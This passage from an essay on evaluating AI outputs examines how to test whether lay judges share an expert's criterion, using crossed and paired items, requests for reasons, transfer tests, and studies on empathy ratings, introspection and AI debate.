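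The study also gives little information about disagreements like the one over ibuprofen. The codebooks contained most of what a judge needed, and the coders were not allowed to consult anything else. A text about taxes or gun laws seldom contains a word like "ramipril", whose importance only a specialist would recognise.

### Experts and crowds on empathic replies

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found that experts often agreed with one another while lay judges disagreed with the experts. The researchers wanted to know who could judge whether AI companions respond well to people in distress, but they used 200 text conversations between people, in which one person described a personal problem and the other tried to offer support.

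Three of the researchers served as the experts. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The experts, crowd workers and language models all answered the same 21 rating questions, taken from four ways of assessing empathy. Each question applied to 50 of the conversations. The table gives agreement on five of the questions. As before, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance, but this scale penalises large differences in rating more than small ones. The experts' figure is the median of the three pairs.

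| What the judges rated | Experts with one another | Experts with the crowd | Experts with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

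Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.33 between experts and the crowd, and 0.60 between experts and the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as questions and advice, and less about whether a reply showed understanding.

The more the experts agreed with one another on a question, the more they tended to agree with the model (a correlation of 0.67). For the crowd, the correlation was only 0.17, so the crowd was not much more likely to agree with the experts on questions the experts found easy.

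People can tell whether a reply contains practical advice without a theory of communication. The experts agreed well on this, so the concept was fairly settled, but the crowd's ratings still did not match theirs. Lower effort or a different use of the rating scale would explain the mismatch better than a lack of expert knowledge, and Kumar and colleagues mention effort as one possibility.

Judgements about dismissing emotions depend more on training. In one conversation, the person offering support wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the other person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. One crowd worker agreed, but the other three thought it validated the other person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or showed understanding.

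In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median rating marked a reply as dismissive, at least one crowd worker took the same reply as validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowd, because up to 11 workers rated each conversation but only three experts did, so the workers had more chances to differ. But the crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and careless mistakes alone would not obviously produce such a consistent difference.

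Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay judges rate a speaker's good intentions, while experts rate what the speaker actually wrote. If so, the two groups will agree whenever a well-meaning speaker also writes a skilful reply. Judges who use different criteria can also partly agree. In another conversation, the experts and a crowd worker all thought that a reply showed some understanding of a lonely person's feelings. The experts based this on the sentence "Being alone is difficult", and the worker based it on the writer's remark about reconnecting with an old friend.

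Two further findings make random mistakes a less likely explanation. Averaging the ratings of several crowd workers did not raise their agreement to the experts' level. Workers on one of the four sets of conversations also fell short of that level, even though they had received up to an hour of instruction and feedback on 100 ratings. An hour may not be enough to acquire a skill, so this evidence does not fully rule out a lack of skill.

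The experts may not always have been right, either. For six questions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had originally asked for support, who judged how far a reply would make them feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. The crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with a median agreement of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that both the crowd and the people seeking support may have given generous ratings out of politeness. But a person's own report is better evidence of how they will feel than an expert's theory. A company should therefore ask experts whether a reply follows good practice, but it might do better to ask laypeople whether the reply comforts people.

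### A literary imitation

Experts can also rely on a criterion that laypeople could learn quickly. In an example from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), three readers with Master of Fine Arts degrees compared two imitations of the novelist Junot Díaz, one by a writer with the same kind of degree and one by an AI system. All three thought the human writer had come closer to Díaz's style.

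One judge explained that the original narrator is chatty and colloquial and describes mainly what he can see. The human writer had kept this style. The AI passage dwelt on the narrator's feelings and used "overwrought metaphors" that have no counterpart in the original.

The example is a single pair of passages, so it does not show how often expert readers agree. The paper's main finding, also its title, is that readers preferred writing by AI trained on copyrighted books to writing by experts. But the expert's explanation suggests how a lay reader could go wrong on a pair like this one. Someone who thinks elaborate metaphors are a mark of literary writing might prefer the AI passage, much as the lay judge prefers a gentle tone. He would need only the original passage and someone to point out the difference to follow the expert's reasoning.

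## Testing whether agreement rests on the same criterion

A company has four ways to find out why a lay judge agrees with a pharmacist. It can show both judges answers whose tone is a poor guide to whether the answers are safe, or change one medical detail in an answer and see whether the verdicts change. It can also ask both judges for their reasons, or train the lay judge and test him on new hard cases. Any of these methods can mislead, but the company learns more from each of them than from an overall rate of agreement.

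### What one agreement figure hides

Suppose a lay judge and a pharmacist mark 1,000 answers, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. They agree on 98% of the easy answers and 58% of the hard ones, which makes 784 + 116 = 900 agreements. The overall rate of 90% is well above the 75% that OpenAI looked for in raters for InstructGPT, but the rate on the hard answers is only slightly above the 50% expected if both judges had tossed coins.

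Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate we would expect if each judge assigned verdicts at random but kept the same proportion of each verdict. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If both judges mark half the easy answers and half the hard answers safe, p_e is 0.5, and kappa is 0.80 for all the answers together and 0.16 for the hard ones. Correcting for chance therefore reveals the problem only if the company calculates kappa separately for the hard answers.

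Kappa can fall when one verdict is rare, even if the judges are just as accurate. Suppose two judges each reach the correct verdict 95% of the time, independently, so that they agree on 90.5% of answers. If half the answers are unsafe, kappa is 0.81. If only 2% are unsafe, each judge marks about 6.8% "not safe", mostly by mistake. Chance agreement rises to 87.3%, and kappa falls to 0.25. A company should therefore not compare kappas from sets with very different proportions of unsafe answers. It can also report how often the lay judge agrees with the pharmacist's "safe" verdicts and, separately, with her "not safe" ones.

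To calculate agreement on the hard answers, the company needs to know which answers are hard. It can help to check for differential item functioning, as psychologists do when they design tests. An item shows differential item functioning if people from two groups who are equally good overall have different chances of getting it right. In the educational testing formula that Kordi and colleagues used, such an item has a different difficulty β for each group.

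Lay judges and pharmacists will rarely have equal scores, but lay judges and first-year pharmacy students might. Suppose there are 30 people in each group, everyone gets 40 of 50 items right, and 27 students but 6 lay judges reject the ibuprofen. The odds of a correct verdict are 27/3 = 9 for the students and 6/24 = 0.25 for the lay judges, an odds ratio of 36. Since the totals are equal, the lay judges must have done better on other items. Perhaps the students rejected some harmless answers because they recognised the name of a drug they had just studied.

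The company can run this check on verdicts it already has, without guessing which cue the lay judges use. The result shows where the groups differ but not why. The check can also miss a problem that affects most of the test, because that problem affects the total score too. Test designers therefore try to match people on items they have reason to think work alike in both groups. Easy items are little help for this, even if they seem suitable, because nearly everyone gets them right, and two people with perfect scores on them may not be equally good.

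### Crossed items

A lay judge could agree with the pharmacist on 58% of hard answers for different reasons. A judge who goes only by tone and dose will do so if those cues happen to suggest the pharmacist's verdict on 58% of the answers. A judge who ignores tone and mostly guesses could reach the same figure. Researchers can distinguish these two judges by using crossed items, where the surface cue conflicts with the expert's criterion.

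The ibuprofen answer is one such item, and the drug methotrexate can supply two more. People with rheumatoid arthritis usually take it once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Suppose a woman has normal blood tests and takes no other medicines. She writes that her doctor has prescribed 15 mg of methotrexate in 2.5 mg tablets, and she asks how to take it.

- One answer gently recommends a single tablet each morning with breakfast, and a call to the doctor if she feels unwell. The lay judge marks it safe, and the pharmacist marks it not safe.
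- Another answer tells her bluntly to swallow six tablets together every Monday and none on any other day. The lay judge marks it not safe, and the pharmacist marks it safe.

The answers recommend similar amounts over a week, 17.5 mg and 15 mg, but daily doses give the body no time to recover.

A test needs both gentle answers that are dangerous and alarming answers that are safe. If it crossed items only in the first way, a lay judge could pass by becoming suspicious and rejecting everything. With both kinds included, he would also reject the safe answer of six tablets on Monday, which would show that he wasn't using the experts' criterion.

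A test works best when it mixes crossed items with ordinary ones in equal numbers. The table gives invented results for a lay judge who marked 100 answers, 25 of each type.

| Tone and dose | Marked safe, of 25 that the pharmacist accepts | Marked safe, of 25 that she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 24 | 20 |
| Alarming | 6 | 1 |

On the 50 ordinary items, where tone and dose suggest the right verdict, he agrees with her 96% of the time. On the 50 crossed items, he agrees 22% of the time. The design also shows how much each feature affects his verdicts. On average, he is 74 percentage points more likely to call an answer "safe" if it is reassuring than if it is alarming, but only 18 points more likely if it is actually safe than if it is unsafe.

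This result doesn't prove that he has the wrong criterion, because a careful layman who didn't know that methotrexate is a weekly drug would also fail both items. To find out whether he failed because of his criterion or because he lacked that fact, the company can repeat the test with similar items and give him a fact sheet on the drugs.

Passing can also be misleading, because a lay judge whose aunt takes methotrexate may know the rule about weekly doses and nothing else. The company should therefore use many different drugs. Crossed items also test only the cue the researcher thought of. A lay judge might ignore tone and trust any answer that mentions a doctor. If safe and unsafe answers mention doctors equally often, his results will be random, and the researcher will not know why.

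### Paired items

A paired item has two versions that differ in one feature that matters to the expert. For example, one version tells a patient on 10 mg of methotrexate to take four tablets together once a week, and the other says once a day. The pharmacist accepts the first version and rejects the second. If the lay judge gives both the same verdict, the feature did not affect his judgment. The physics-problem study included one such pair, two problems that differed only in the final question.

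The company can also change the answer's tone and keep its medical content the same. If the lay judge rejects the weekly dose when the answer is blunt but accepts it when the answer is gentle, tone affects his verdict, even if he says it doesn't.

Pairs are more precise than crossed items, but their purpose is easier to guess. Someone who reads the two versions in a row will notice the changed word and suspect that it matters. The researcher can prevent this by giving the versions to different people or separating them with many other items. She also has to make sure that only one thing changes. Adding a blood test to a question makes it longer and more medical, and a lay judge might become more cautious for that reason alone.

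Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that varied five factors. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The files differed in whether they mentioned that she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. Some participants also expected to meet her. The women then rated how much they liked her and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible they thought she was. The researchers could calculate the real effect of each factor on each rating by subtracting the average without the factor from the average with it, and compare these effects with what the women said had influenced them.

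### Asking for reasons

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't know what they rely on when they make a judgment. Asking judges for their reasons may therefore not reveal their criterion, although it is easy and seems the most direct method. In a study in a shop, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had any effect.

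Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgment by reporting what would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than by looking back at how they made it. For example, a stocking's weave is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on the table, so people would cite the weave. On this account, people's reports should be accurate when the real influence is also a plausible one.

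The experiment with the job applicant fits the account. For intelligence, the women's reports of what had influenced them correlated at 0.94 with the real effects of the details. For the other three ratings, the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14. Other people, who saw only a summary of each detail instead of a file, guessed its effect. Their guesses closely matched the women's reports, and for intelligence they were just as accurate. A correct reason is therefore no evidence of insight into one's own judgment if a stranger could have guessed it. But each correlation covers only five details, so the figures are rough.

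Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report accurately.

More recent evidence is more favorable to people's reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed in nine ways, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the participants in the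 studies of homes had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were only slightly lower without them. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they knew something about their choices that observers could not infer.

Morris and colleagues studied preferences and listed the relevant features on the screen. A judge of medical answers has to find the relevant features in the text, and as Polanyi argued, an expert may rely on some that she cannot name. The result still suggests that, instead of asking judges "Why?", a company would do better to ask each one, after 100 verdicts, how much the tone, the dose, the patient's age and the other medicines had mattered. It could then compare the replies with weights estimated from the verdicts.

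*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to Nisbett and Wilson, argues that sceptics have confused introspecting on a decision with knowing its psychological causes. Someone could be aware of choosing a pair of stockings without knowing that its position influenced him. This distinction may answer the sceptics' doubts about introspection, but it does not help the company, which needs to know what caused the judge's verdict.

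People with different criteria may give the same reason, and people with the same criterion may describe it differently, so reasons are most useful for suggesting new items. If the lay judge says he rejected the ibuprofen because the man was 74, the company can change the age to 40 and see whether he still rejects it.

### Transfer to new cases

In a transfer test, the company trains the lay judge on some hard cases and tests him on others. If he learns from the ibuprofen case that some painkillers can harm weak kidneys, he should also reject naproxen. A more demanding test uses a different kind of medicine, such as a gel for mouth thrush that dangerously increases the effect of the blood thinner warfarin, and lets him look up interactions in a reference book. He will look up the gel if he has learned to ask what else the patient takes, but not if he has only learned a rule about painkillers.

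Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, included a transfer test in a study of lay judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each, with one true claim and one false claim in every pair. Participants first said which claim in a pair they believed. They then read a three-round debate in which two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the claims.

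One group of 92 people then judged the same pair of claims again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), as nineteen people switched from the false claim to the true one and four switched the other way. In a separate group of 80 people, who each questioned a single AI adviser that might be defending either claim, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

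A third group, of 89 people, read a debate about one pair of claims and then judged a different pair on the same topic. For instance, someone might read about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, then judge whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first pair before the debate and 58.4% on the new pair afterwards. These data do not establish that the benefit of debate transfers to related claims, although Carro and colleagues describe it that way.

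The reported p-value for this group is 1.0, after correction for the number of tests in the study. The test compares the final accuracy of 58.4% with chance, not with earlier accuracy, because people judged different claims each time. Without the correction, 52 right answers out of 89 would give a p-value of about 0.14, which is still weak evidence.

Carro and colleagues rely on final accuracy being almost the same whether people judged the debated claims or new ones. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 percentage points, which is compatible with a large loss of accuracy on new claims. The groups also started at different levels of accuracy. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points in the group that judged the debated claims again and by 7.9 points in the group that judged new ones, and the second figure compares accuracy on different claims. Nobody asked the participants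 what they believed about the new claims before the debate, so some may already have known the right answer.

Even a clear success would have shown less than the company needs. A reader who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners existed can work out that the crash involved a commercial flight. The reader can learn that one fact, which has several consequences, without learning to judge new questions as an expert would.

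People's own knowledge also complicates earlier results. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues and suggested that participants had answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55% on average. A model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and accepts the model's answer to everything else, they will be right on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85% of the questions. They beat both their own score and the model's without evaluating any of the model's answers. With a model that is right 98% of the time, this policy improves on the model's score by less than one percentage point.

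The link between longer conversations and wrong answers on the exam questions fits this explanation. Recchia and colleagues found the link again in data from a repetition of the experiment with a stronger model. They found no such link in the other task, where participants could seldom have known the answer because the questions were about long stories that nobody had time to finish. The evidence is indirect, since people probably also talk longer about questions they find hard.

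A transfer test therefore needs a measure of what the lay judge knew beforehand, and preferably a second group that gets no training. If he passes, the company still learns only how he judges now, because the training may have given him a criterion he did not have when he agreed with the pharmacist about the headache. In that case, his success would support premise 4, that lay judges can come to agree on hard cases with practice or help, but not premise 2 or 3. If he fails, the training may have been too short.

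### Limits that come from the experts

All four tests treat the expert's verdict as correct, but experts disagree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge whether AI models had answered medical exam questions correctly. The physicians could see a reference answer, yet the average kappa between pairs of physicians was only 0.61. A lay judge who reached 0.61 with one physician would therefore have agreed with that physician as well as two physicians agreed with each other on average. A company should compare lay judges' agreement with experts to experts' agreement with each other on the same items.

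A judge can agree with an expert more often than two experts agree with each other. If each expert is right 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently, two experts agree on 82% of items, but a judge who is always right agrees with each of them on 90%. A judge can agree with an expert on more than 90% of items only by making some of the same mistakes.

Philipp and colleagues also asked the physicians to rate each question as easy, medium or hard. Agreement on difficulty was only 0.21 on a similar scale. Two pharmacists at a company may therefore pick quite different sets of answers as the hard ones.

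Experts can also share a mistake, as the physicists who reported N-rays did. In that case a lay judge who has learned the experts' error will pass tests that a judge who is right would fail. A company can discover the mistake only from evidence that does not depend on the experts' verdicts, such as outcomes for patients who followed the advice.

Finally, only someone who knows the expert's criterion can write a crossed item. The methotrexate items were easy to write because pharmacists know that the drug is taken weekly. Nobody can write such items for questions that no human can answer. Researchers can test an oversight method on questions that experts can answer, but they have to assume that it works as well on questions that no one can.

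### What each result supports

| Result | What a researcher may conclude | What she cannot yet rule out |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement on ordinary items, with no crossed items | The lay judge can replace the expert on similar items, while the cue and the criterion go together | That he uses a surface cue |
| High agreement on ordinary items, opposite verdicts on both kinds of crossed item | Tone and dose strongly affect his verdicts | That he has the expert's criterion and lacks facts |
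| Opposite verdicts on crossed items at first, agreement on similar ones once he has a fact sheet | He probably had the criterion and lacked the facts | That the fact sheet also taught him what to look for |
| Agreement on both kinds of crossed item, with many different drugs | He does not rely mainly on the cue that the items tested | That he uses another cue |
| His verdict changes with the medical detail and not with the tone | He relies on that detail | That he would miss other details |
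| Both judges give the same reasons | The reasons are worth testing with new items | That one or both made them up afterwards |
| Better verdicts after training, but only on the cases taught | He has learned those cases | That the training was too short or the test too small |
| Better verdicts on new hard cases than an untrained group | He can now apply what he learned to new cases | That he had a different criterion before the training |
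| Experts disagree with one another as often as with him | He does no worse than another expert on these items | That he and the experts disagree for different reasons |
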